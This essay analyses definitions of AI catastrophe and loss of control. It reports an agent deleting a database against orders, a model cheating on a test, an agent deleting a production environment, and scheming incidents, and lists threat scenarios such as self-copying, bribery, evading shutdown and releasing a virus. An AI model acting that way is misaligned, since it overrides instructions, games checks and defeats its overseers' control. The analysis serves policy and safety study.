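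AI Impacts randomly assigned other respondents different wordings. One version added a limit of 100 years. Another asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control future AI systems. Everyone also answered a question about "extremely bad" outcomes of advanced AI, with human extinction as the example. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 10% for the question about inability to control AI and 5% for the other questions.

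That is the wrong way round, because extinction from failing to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be the more probable of the two. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups had very different opinions to begin with. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can double a median.

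AI Impacts stresses that the answers were similar, with a median of at least 5% whichever question it used. That supports the claim that researchers take the risk seriously, but other statistics vary more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question.

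The latest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024 but was published only in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The median had doubled from 5%, while the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. In 2023, a change of wording had moved the median by just as much. A reader who sees "5%" in one article and "10%" in another can't tell whether researchers changed their minds or the surveyors changed the question.

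Individual answers vary far more than the medians do. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the quartiles in the December 2024 survey were 1% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Some of that spread may come from the question, which leaves respondents to decide which kinds of disempowerment are as severe as extinction. A researcher who expects AI systems to run the world well might answer 90% or 1%, depending on whether they count that outcome as severe enough. The answers also aren't estimates of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because disempowerment need not destroy anything a respondent considers desirable.

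Wording matters even more for dates. In the same survey, the median year by which researchers gave even odds was 2042 for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for automating every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the equivalent gap in the 2023 survey at more than 69 years.

### A yardstick for AI agents

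*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) approaches the problem from the theory of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what its designer wanted. Theorists have proved results about how much worse such an agent performs than the best possible agent. But an agent can fall short of the best and still do a lot of good, so these results don't distinguish disappointing performance from catastrophic performance.

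The definition uses a standard model of decision-making. The world is in some state, the agent's actions affect which state comes next, and each state has a reward that represents how much the designer likes it. The value of a trajectory (a sequence of states) is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. An agent's performance, V, is the expected value of the trajectories it produces.

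Comparing V with best-case value has the problem just described. Marklund and colleagues also reject comparing it with worst-case value, which is what an agent would produce if it knew exactly what the designer wanted and set out to do the opposite. Their reason is that most people in the field worry less about malicious AI than about AI that does terrible damage as a by-product of some other goal. People who cut down a rainforest cause a catastrophe for the animals in it, but deliberately torturing the animals would be much worse.

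One proposal uses two other reference points. **Baseline value**, written V∅, is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below the baseline is harmful, but not necessarily catastrophic. For example, a robot that knocks over a vase leaves its owner slightly worse off than if there were no robot.

**Orthogonal value**, written V⊥, is the value of a trajectory unrelated to what the designer wants. People have long arranged the actual world to suit themselves, and they will go on doing so. Evolution has also fitted human needs to what was already here, such as oxygen. An orthogonal trajectory has none of these advantages. It doesn't start from the world people have arranged, and nothing later steers it towards what they like.

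The orthogonal trajectory differs from another common comparison, an agent that acts at random. A robot that moves at random will probably leave a city standing, so it will perform only slightly below the baseline, whereas the orthogonal trajectory scrambles the city itself.

The definition then places the agent on a scale between the two reference points. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

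V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

In other words, the agent has wiped out at least a fraction η of the difference between the baseline and the orthogonal value. This has the same form as Greaves's definition, with η in place of α. The main difference is that she measures the loss against extinction, while Marklund and colleagues measure it against a world unrelated to anyone's wishes.

The worked example uses a marker on a 48-by-48 grid. The designer has a favourite square and a most disliked square, and both could be anywhere on the grid. The reward is highest near the favourite and lowest near the disliked square. The marker starts fairly close to the favourite, which represents past human effort. If nobody deploys an agent, the marker moves one step closer to the favourite 80% of the time and otherwise stays put, which represents continuing human effort.

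With these settings the baseline value is about 7.8, with about 4.1 from the good starting position and 3.7 from later improvement. The orthogonal value is exactly 0. Any given square is as likely to be near the disliked square as near the favourite, so rewards and penalties cancel out on average along a path that ignores both. Performance is therefore 0.5-catastrophic if it is at or below 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 7.8 = 3.9.

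| Performance | What it could represent | Highest η at which it is η-catastrophic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 7.8 | An agent that gets the marker to the favourite square faster than people would | None |
| 7.8 | No difference from having no agent | 0 |
| 4.1 | An agent that always chooses "stay" | 0.47 |
| 3.9 | Half the difference lost | 0.5 |
| 0 | No better than a path unrelated to the designer's wishes | 1 |

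The agent that always chooses "stay" destroys nothing, but while it is in charge the marker never gets closer to the favourite square. The designer therefore loses all 3.7 of the expected improvement, nearly half the value at stake. Similarly, under Bostrom's definition, humanity could lose its potential without losing anything it already has. The table also shows that "catastrophic" needs a stated value of η, since an agent that changes nothing is technically 0-catastrophic.

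### A city in Minecraft

Marklund and colleagues concede that the grid example doesn't show why a fall from 7.8 to 0 deserves to be called catastrophic, since nobody cares what happens to a marker on a grid. To show why, they use Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. In this example, a player has spent a very long time building a city and is thinking of deploying an AI agent to help finish it. The baseline is what the city would become if the player kept building it alone.

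The orthogonal value depends on which unrelated trajectory we use, and there are many. Marklund and colleagues choose the one with the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. In a world of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 types of block, a Python program can make every cell random in 12 symbols, not counting the parts that every such program shares. The result is a jumble with no streets, parks or houses. Another short program describes a world that is entirely air.

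An equally short program almost certainly couldn't describe a pleasant city instead, because it would need to specify what the player likes about cities, and 12 symbols aren't enough for that. They also aren't enough to describe the player's nightmare, such as a city of giant spiders for someone with a phobia. So the simplest trajectory leaves the player with no city, which is dreadful after so much work but far better than the worst case. Marklund and colleagues present this as an informal argument, and it seems to match what most people would mean by a catastrophe in the game.

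### Where the definition is weakest

The choice of Python looks arbitrary, because the shortest program depends on the language. Marklund and colleagues partly answer this objection. They expect the argument to work in any commonly used language, and they prove a general result that limits how much probability a simple distribution can give to rare outcomes. But they admit that someone could construct a language in which the player's ideal city has the shortest description. They call such languages pathological, and leave open whether there is a deeper reason that simple worlds are bad.

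This definition doesn't resolve whose preferences should count, because "catastrophic" means catastrophic from the designer's perspective. If the designer cares only about a company's profits, then an agent that raises profits by poisoning a river isn't catastrophic to any degree. Critics of "potential" likewise complained that the definition of existential risk depends on somebody's values. Here, at least, those values are explicit in a reward function, which one could replace with another person's.

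The definition also applies to an agent's expected performance before deployment, not to what happens afterwards. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of raising the value in the grid example to 8 and a 1% chance of reducing it to 0. Its expected performance is 7.92, which is above the baseline, so it isn't catastrophic even if the value does fall to 0. Marklund and colleagues chose this because they want to assess the process of designing an agent. The average also covers the designer's uncertainty about their own preferences, which nobody has yet written out in code. An investigator classifying an accident afterwards would need a different definition.

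The baseline is also a problem because it falls if the rest of the world gets worse, which makes the same agent look better. In the grid example, an agent with a performance of 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic when the baseline is 7.8, but it is an improvement if the baseline drops to 3. The same weakness affects the safety policies that let a company discount its own contribution when a rival is equally dangerous.

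The definition stops making sense if the baseline falls below the orthogonal value. Suppose the baseline is −2 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that raises the value to −1 has made things better, yet it counts as 1-catastrophic because −1 is below 0. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they expect the baseline to be higher in realistic examples. They describe the exceptions as contrived, such as a world in which human activity tends to make things worse by the designer's own standards. However, someone who thinks the harm humans do to animals outweighs everything else might say we already live in that world.

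## What do existing definitions of loss of control say?

Unlike a catastrophe, loss of control isn't bad by definition. Some definitions cover only AI systems that threaten catastrophe, while others would cover a chatbot that writes 130 words when asked for 100.

The two definitions with the broadest backing date from 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large panel of experts for governments, describes AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025, and companies can choose to follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre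 at Georgetown University. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the Safety Report and also chaired one of the Code's working groups.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, collects several other definitions. They include one from the 2025 Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, and one from a report on emergency preparedness by RAND, an American research institute. The playbook also quotes the Gladstone Action Plan, which the company Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department in 2024, and a statement from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Two American senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, put a much longer definition into a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. *AI Loss of Control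 Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, proposes another definition.

The last two definitions come from unofficial talks on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since 2019. Each side writes a glossary to tell the other exactly what it means by its terms. On 20 January 2026, Brookings added one term to the American glossary (Brookings, 2024) but did not say which. The term was probably "loss of control", because Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), which covers only that term, had appeared about three weeks earlier.

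| Source and version | Core wording | What it describes | Can people regain control? | Must it threaten catastrophe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" | A state of the AI | Not by any clear path | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February 2026 | "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible" | A state of the AI | At extreme cost, if at all | No |
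| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | "outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control" | A state of the AI | Not by any clear path | No |
| IDAIS Shanghai statement, 2025 | "outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks" | A state of the AI | Unstated | Yes |
| Gladstone Action Plan, 2024 | "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact" | A state of the AI | No | No |
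| RAND, July 2025 | "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" a general-purpose AI | A failure of oversight | Unstated | "Potentially" |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, July 2025 | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | An ability people lose | Unstated | No |
| Brookings, probably January 2026 | "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system" | An ability people lack | Unstated | No |
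| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (IST), February 2026 | Operator can't "prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes" | Both together | No | No |
| Tsinghua CISS, 28 December 2025 | AI misses "human-intended objectives", or people can't oversee it and intervene effectively | Either one | Unstated | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 29 September 2025 | Seven behaviours, such as one "contrary to its instruction or programming" | What the AI does | Unstated | No |

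### From "no clear path" to "extremely costly"

The Safety Report changed its definition between editions. The 2025 phrase "no clear path" concerns what people know at the time, while the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concerns how costly it would be to regain control. Suppose a model has copied itself to thousands of servers, and engineers know they could remove it by switching off every data centre in the country for a week. Read literally, the 2025 wording excludes this case because the engineers have a clear path, but the 2026 wording includes it because that path is extremely costly.

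Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the 2025 wording left such cases open. The new wording settles them, although it gives no figure for "extremely costly". It also excludes some cases that the old wording might have included. For example, a company might spend two days looking for a way to stop a system and then find that a simple command works. The company had no clear path to regaining control during those two days, but regaining it was not "extremely costly".

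### Who loses what

Some definitions describe an ability that people lose, and others describe a state that the AI enters. The two usually go together, but a hypothetical case can fit one kind of definition and not the other. In one such case, a system follows every instruction, but its off switch is broken and nobody can repair it. The EU wording plausibly covers this because people have lost the ability to shut the system down, although the system has done none of the seven things on the Hawley–Blumenthal list. In another case, a system breaks a rule while an engineer watches with a working off switch. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers this case, but the Brookings definition doesn't.

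Tsinghua CISS would count both cases because its definition joins the two ideas with "or". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues would count neither, because they require the system to diverge so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer do anything about the results.

Definitions also differ over whose control matters. If thieves steal a model and run it on their own computers, the developer no longer controls it, but the thieves do. The model therefore isn't "outside of anyone's control" in the Safety Report's sense, though the theft would count as loss of control under a definition based on the developer's control. Many writers on existential risk use the term to mean that humanity as a whole loses control of its future. None of the definitions in the table requires that, and most are met by a single unstoppable system. The Gladstone definition comes closest, because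 the system has to escape "all human efforts" to contain its impact.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people can lose control without the AI or anyone else gaining it, because an AI system could take control away through disruption alone. For example, if a faulty AI system wrecked the software that runs a power grid, the engineers would lose control of the grid, but the AI would not control it either.

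RAND's definition is about oversight rather than control, while the two glossary entries mention both oversight and the power to direct or intervene. A person can have oversight without control, like a clerk who can read every trade an AI system makes but has no way to stop it. A manager who has a working off switch but never looks at the trades has control without oversight, at least until something goes wrong.

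The Chinese entry, from Tsinghua CISS, is also broader than the others because its examples of loss of control include extremists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. It takes this example from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. In this case, people lose control of knowledge, while the AI may be doing exactly what its user asks. Most English-language writers would call this misuse, and *Signals in the Noise* explicitly excludes it from loss of control. An American and a Chinese official could agree to cooperate on "loss of control" while thinking of quite different events, which is the sort of misunderstanding the parallel glossaries are supposed to prevent.

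### Disaster and superintelligence

Only the Shanghai statement clearly makes catastrophe part of its definition of loss of control. RAND's phrase "potentially catastrophic" excludes very little, since many small failures could have been large ones. An AI system that nobody could switch off would count as loss of control under both versions of the Safety Report's definition, even if it only proved theorems on spare computers.

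On most of these definitions, loss of control is a hazard rather than a harm. The EU Code makes this fairly explicit by defining "risks from" people losing an ability. But some people consider loss of control a harm in itself. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, attribute to Gomez the view that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm that we should prevent whatever else follows. This seems right for someone who depends on a system and discovers that nobody can stop it, but the view is harder to apply when nobody has noticed the loss.

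Definitions also differ on how capable the AI must be. Stix and colleagues found that some writers tie loss of control to machines more intelligent than people, or to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The Singapore Consensus refers to "advanced AI systems such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which could match people at most intellectual work). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no such condition in its definition, but it said in February 2026 that loss of control scenarios would require capabilities well beyond those of systems at the time, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no minimum capability, because it defines an AI system as any "model, program, or tool" within the field.

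### Active and passive loss of control

People can lose control of an AI system even if it doesn't resist them. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss of control. In the passive kind, as Barrett and colleagues summarise it, people stop exercising meaningful oversight for various reasons. The 2026 edition attributes this to over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important social functions.

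Active loss of control can happen in two ways. Someone may design or instruct a system to undermine control, perhaps out of malice or because they believe people shouldn't restrict AI. A system may also undermine control because it is misaligned, which is the more common concern according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

In a hypothetical example of the passive kind, a government office uses AI to decide who gets disability benefits. At first, officials check each decision. The system is usually right, so they check fewer, and after ten years the staff who knew how to do the job have retired. The system has never broken a rule or deceived anyone. But if the minister wanted to take the decisions back, payments would stop for months while the office trained new people. *Signals in the Noise* reports a smaller version of this process from interviews with practitioners. As agents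 (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) prove useful, operators review the agents' work less critically and gradually hand over authority without meaning to.

The definitions apply very differently to the benefits office. None of the items in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill clearly applies, and the IST definition does not apply because the system stayed within its authorised constraints. Whether the EU wording applies depends on whether officials still have the "ability" to shut the system down when doing so would leave people without money. The wording of the 2026 Safety Report fits the case better than the 2025 wording did, because there is a clear way to regain control but it is extremely costly. However, a footnote in the 2026 report limits its discussion of loss of control to active scenarios, and the report covers similar passive scenarios partly under risks to human autonomy.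 A reader who copied the definition without the footnote would get a broader concept than the one the report assesses.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions that people could deliberately give up control by releasing highly agentic systems. This case fits neither label well, because people don't drift into it and the AI doesn't have to undermine anything.

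### The deleted database

Stix and colleagues use a real incident to show how much the EU and Safety Report definitions differ. A coding agent wiped a production database, the live data a business runs on, after its user explicitly told it not to make any changes.

Under the EU wording, this was arguably loss of control because the user gave a clear instruction and the agent did the opposite, so the user couldn't "reliably direct" it. The same reasoning covers another of their examples, a model that cheats to get a high score on a test. If this reasoning is right, loss of control in the EU sense already happens with products on the market.

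However, the argument depends on how we read "or" in the Code's reference to the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The incident counts if losing any one of these abilities is enough, but not if people have to lose all three, because the user could still stop the agent. Although English allows both readings, the first seems more natural for a safety rule, since a model that nobody can shut down is worrying even if it currently takes directions. "Reliably" is also open to interpretation. An agent that obeys 999 of every 1,000 instructions is reliable enough for drafting emails, though perhaps not for managing the only copy of a company's records.

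Under the 2025 Safety Report's wording, the incident isn't loss of control. Stix and colleagues note that regaining control was simple, so there was a clear path to doing so. The incident isn't loss of control under the 2026 wording either, because regaining control took little effort. Controlling the agent is a separate matter from recovering the data. Even if the company had no backup and permanently lost all its data, it could have regained control of the agent in a few seconds.

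IST's definition is less clear on this point because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give two versions. In their executive summary, the operator can't revert the *outcomes*, but in their introduction, the operator can't revert the *system* to a previous safe state. If there was no backup, the deletion arguably meets the first version, since nobody can undo it, but not the second, since someone can restart the agent with its old settings.

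Among the remaining definitions, the Hawley–Blumenthal list easily covers the incident, and so does the first half of the Tsinghua definition, because the agent failed to do what people intended. The Shanghai statement doesn't cover it, because an incident affecting one company's database falls well short of a catastrophic or existential risk.

An agent can also do this kind of damage without disobeying anyone. In December 2025, according to *Signals in the Noise*, Amazon Web Services gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent deleted the whole production environment and rebuilt it, which caused a 13-hour outage. *Signals in the Noise* describes the system as working as designed. The agent doesn't seem to have broken any explicit order, so it is less obvious that people had lost the ability to direct it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would still cover the outage if the operators hadn't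 intended the agent's task to extend that far.

### Two lists

The second sentence of the EU Code's definition, which Barrett and colleagues quote in full, lists what the risks "may emerge" from. A model might deceive people, seek power or resist attempts to change its goals. It might also copy or improve itself, reason about itself, or build and improve other AI without human help. The list also includes models whose aims don't match what people intend or value. The definition therefore includes both the ability that people lose and possible causes of the loss.

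The word "may" means that nothing on the list is necessary for loss of control. The first sentence could still apply if the coding agent deleted the database through incompetence. Nothing on the list is sufficient either. A developer might ask a model to improve another model and supervise every step, and nobody would have lost any ability. The list is still useful because a tester can check whether a model is able to copy itself before anyone has lost control of it. But a company that tests only for the listed sources could miss an ordinary failure that leaves people just as unable to stop the system.

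The Hawley–Blumenthal bill works differently, since each item on its list is enough by itself. An AI system is in a "loss-of-control scenario" if it does any of the following:

- acts contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals different from the intended ones;
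- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last item mentions harm. Read literally, the first covers the chatbot that wrote 130 words instead of 100, and the second covers an email filter that puts a message from the user's boss in the spam folder despite a rule against it. Most software malfunctions would qualify if the software used AI. A lawyer could argue that "otherwise" makes the first six items examples of unpredictable behaviour that harms humanity. That reading would exclude the spam filter, but probably also the deleted database.

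The definition's breadth matters less because the bill's main duties depend on how much computation was used to train a system, not on how loss of control is defined. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The definition would still affect what the department looks for, since the programme would collect data on how likely each system is to cause "adverse AI incidents", including loss-of-control scenarios. If testers counted every disobeyed instruction as loss of control, they would find it constantly in every model, and the results would be of little use for identifying the dangerous ones.

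### How broad should the definition be?

One argument for a broad definition is that it matches how people use "loss of control" elsewhere. Stix and colleagues found that in other safety-critical industries, the term can cover a car that turns away from the driver's intended path or an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path. A driver who skids on ice and recovers has briefly lost control of the car. It would be strange to say that she never lost control just because she had a clear path to regaining it. But these industries use the term so inconsistently that it can also mean a leak of personal data or a missing radioactive source, and Stix and colleagues concluded that they couldn't borrow a definition from other industries.

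A broad definition also lets people learn from small failures. If a company has to report an agent that ignores a stop command for ten seconds, a regulator may be able to intervene before an agent ignores one for ten days. Under the Safety Report's definition, the company would have nothing to report until someone had tried to regain control and found it extremely costly or impossible.

The main argument against a broad term is that it makes everything sound equally alarming. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", where people hear "loss of control" applied to minor faults and come to regard the serious version as speculation. *Signals in the Noise* cites the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The Observatory analysed more than 183,000 transcripts that users had shared publicly and found 698 credible incidents related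 to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Scheming here means that an AI system covertly pursued aims its users hadn't given it. Yet *Signals in the Noise* says that its methods for detecting loss of control haven't been validated on real incidents "because none have been confirmed". A journalist could therefore cite the same paper for either 698 loss-of-control incidents or none.

A narrow definition is especially useful for planning emergency responses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 Safety Report's wording to limit the term to scenarios that pose catastrophic or existential risk, which need a different and more urgent response. This aim is sensible, but the wording doesn't quite achieve it because, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, permanently losing control won't always lead to catastrophe. The theorem-proving AI on spare computers, for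 example, would meet the definition but probably wouldn't need an urgent response.

A definition's narrowness also matters when governments decide what to work on. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios and recommends that governments keep monitoring the capabilities that could enable them. It notes that South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the American equivalent concentrates on risks such as weapons and cybersecurity. The finding could hardly apply to a coding agent that exceeds its instructions, because that has already happened. Someone who combined the finding with the Hawley–Blumenthal definition would wrongly conclude that ordinary malfunctions are unlikely.

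One compromise is to keep the term narrow and use other words for the warning signs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call behaviours such as deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources "indicators", and propose warning levels from 0 to 5. Isolated incidents in deployed products belong at level 2, while level 5 means control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrections don't work. Stix and colleagues instead keep one broad term and divide it into three grades. Either approach would let a company report the deleted database without implying that humanity was in danger.

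The EU's ability-based wording seems the better starting point for a duty to report incidents, provided that someone specifies how unreliable a model has to be. A power to shut down data centres needs a definition closer to the 2026 Safety Report's, with an explicit severity condition, because nobody should be able to use that power over a minor incident such as a misfiled email.

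## Can loss of control be graded by its consequences?

One definition could serve both reporting duties and emergency powers if it graded loss of control instead of setting a single threshold. The most developed attempt is *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which Apollo Research first posted on 19 November 2025 and revised two days later. It offers an outcome definition, with three grades that depend on how much damage an event does and how hard it is to stop:

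- **Deviation.** The event causes a small amount of harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control.** The event causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control.** The event is as severe as possible and permanent. The main example is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues count only Bounded and Strict events as loss of control. The incident in which a coding agent deleted a database is a Deviation, so it does not count as loss of control under their scheme.

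The grades combine severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which includes stopping both the AI system and whatever it has already set off. If an AI system released a virus, engineers might switch the system off within an hour while the epidemic went on for years. Persistence doesn't include how hard the damage is to repair. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, as opposed to standing the fallen ones back up.

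### Twelve scenarios with a price

Because the existing definitions conflict, Stix and colleagues looked at how writers describe AI going out of control. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, most of which never used the term "loss of control", and applied three filters. First, a passage had to explain in detail how an outcome came about, through either a story or a step-by-step argument. Second, it had to fit at least one of the four definitions of loss of control in the EU Code, the 2025 Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which left 40 scenarios. Third, the outcome had to be specific enough to estimate its cost in dollars, and only 12 scenarios passed.

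Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Stix and colleagues warn that this share may be too high because extinction is unusually easy to price. A scenario in which AI slowly weakens a country's courts would be much harder to price, so it would be more likely to be left out.

For half of the scenarios, Stix and colleagues found an existing estimate of the cost of a similar event. For the others, they made rough calculations. In one scenario, AI systems that manage electricity grids cause longer and longer blackouts. Stix and colleagues assume that 5% to 15% of demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months. Five per cent is about 82 million megawatt-hours, which comes to $0.82 trillion at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. Fifteen per cent comes to $3.69 trillion at $15,000 per megawatt-hour, and the average of the two totals is about $2.26 trillion.

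They then convert dollars into a score:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, roughly their estimate for extinction, scores 100. Since log10(5.5 × 10^14) is about 14.74, each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The table applies the formula to the cost estimates in the playbook's appendix.

| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Score |
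| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI system copies itself and steals money to bribe people | The story mentions "billions of dollars" | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant makes Americans anxious and distrustful | Medical costs of anxiety disorders | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| Grid systems cause blackouts | Value of the missing electricity | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| A military system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and starts a conflict | Forecasts of a war over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
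| A security system locks people out of American infrastructure | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People struggle to shut down a network of automated production | First three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| An AI system releases a virus that kills 25% to 35% of humanity | $50,000 per death | $120 trillion | 96 |
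| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of two estimates | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The playbook gives the range of its plotted scenarios as $30 billion to $550 trillion, or about 71 to 100 on the scale, but the estimates in its appendix for the theft and the email assistant are well below $30 billion. This doesn't change any grades, because both estimates are still above the boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control.

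### Where the boundaries come from

That boundary comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011 to identify the greatest threats to the country. It treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if the attack caused at least $1 billion in economic losses. Stix and colleagues adjust this for inflation to about $1.4 billion, which scores 62.

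The same assessment used a much lower threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues chose the highest of the economic thresholds. If an AI system attacked a dam and caused $500 million of damage, the event would therefore qualify for the department's list but count only as a Deviation in the playbook. An American threshold is also poorly suited to a small country, where a loss of $1 billion could be most of a year's national income.

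The upper boundary is existential catastrophe. Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of it in the literature, so they describe its position on their graph as illustrative.

The cost at the upper boundary is nearly 400,000 times the cost at the lower one. Bounded loss of control includes eight of the 12 scenarios, including both the theft of $3 billion and a plague that kills a third of humanity. Stix and colleagues expect later research to divide the category further. Emergency planners would need those subdivisions, because a bank's security team could handle the theft but not the plague.

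All 12 scenarios are above the lower boundary. Stix and colleagues infer from this that "loss of control" doesn't refer to smaller events, including those that have happened so far. This inference seems weak because they chose works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about that subject have little reason to invent a detailed story about a deleted database. The term could still apply to small events that these writers didn't think worth describing.

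Their other argument, about the EU Code, is better. The Code lists loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One company's lost database hardly meets these conditions, even if the company had lost the ability to "reliably direct" its agent. Reading the Code's definition of loss of control without these conditions probably makes it broader than the drafters intended.

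### One number on two axes

The playbook plots the scenarios on a graph with persistence along the bottom and severity up the side. But the scenarios rarely contain much detail about persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. All 12 points would therefore lie on a diagonal line whatever happened in the scenarios, so the graph can't show whether severity and persistence are separate.

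In two invented cases, the formula gives the higher score to the system that is easier to stop. In the first, an AI trading system loses $50 billion in ten minutes before the exchange cuts it off with a single command. The formula scores this event 73 for both severity and persistence. In the second, a program copies itself onto a hundred million phones and nobody can remove it, but it only wastes $10 million worth of electricity. This event scores 47 on both axes.

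Neither case fits the verbal definitions of the grades. The trading loss caused great damage but wasn't difficult to contain, while the phone program was impossible to contain but did little damage. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence aren't always equivalent, and they list cases where the two differ as a subject for future research. Until somebody does that research, the scheme in practice grades events only by cost.

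Stix and colleagues have a reasonable case for using cost anyway. Dollar figures are standardised and easy to find, and worse wars, pandemics and power failures generally cost more, as do longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. Stix and colleagues considered scoring the health of each affected person from 0 to 1, or measuring wellbeing, but judged that either method would need much more research before anyone could apply it to AI scenarios.

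Rough estimates may also be good enough for grades this wide. For the infrastructure scenario, the estimate based on Hurricane Sandy was $1.28 trillion and the one based on Hurricane Maria was $25.4 trillion. The second is about 20 times the first, but they give scores of 82 and 91, so the scenario is Bounded either way. Stix and colleagues call the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp".

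### Pricing extinction

Money is least useful as a measure of the most severe outcomes. The playbook's figure for extinction is an average of two estimates. The first, made by the legal scholar Richard Posner in 2004, is $600 trillion. It values each life at $50,000, which implies 12 billion deaths, about 1.5 times the number of people alive today. The second is $487 trillion, the world's total wealth, on the grounds that all of it would be lost if humanity died out. Neither estimate includes future generations, although a catastrophe is "existential" because it destroys humanity's future.

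The grade for extinction doesn't depend on these figures, because Stix and colleagues set the top of the scale at roughly their own estimate for extinction. The value of a life matters more at the lower boundary. If each death costs $50,000, an event has to kill 28,000 people to reach $1.4 billion through deaths alone. An event in which an AI system killed 20,000 people and did no other damage would then be graded a Deviation, the grade for small-scale harm or inconvenience. California's threshold for catastrophe, by contrast, is 51 people dead or seriously injured.

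Stix and colleagues would presumably reject that result. They use $50,000 only for extinction and the deadliest pandemic, and a real event that killed 20,000 people would almost certainly cause other losses. But the lower boundary still needs a separate threshold for deaths, as SB 53 has, because otherwise the grade of a deadly accident depends on how much property it destroys.

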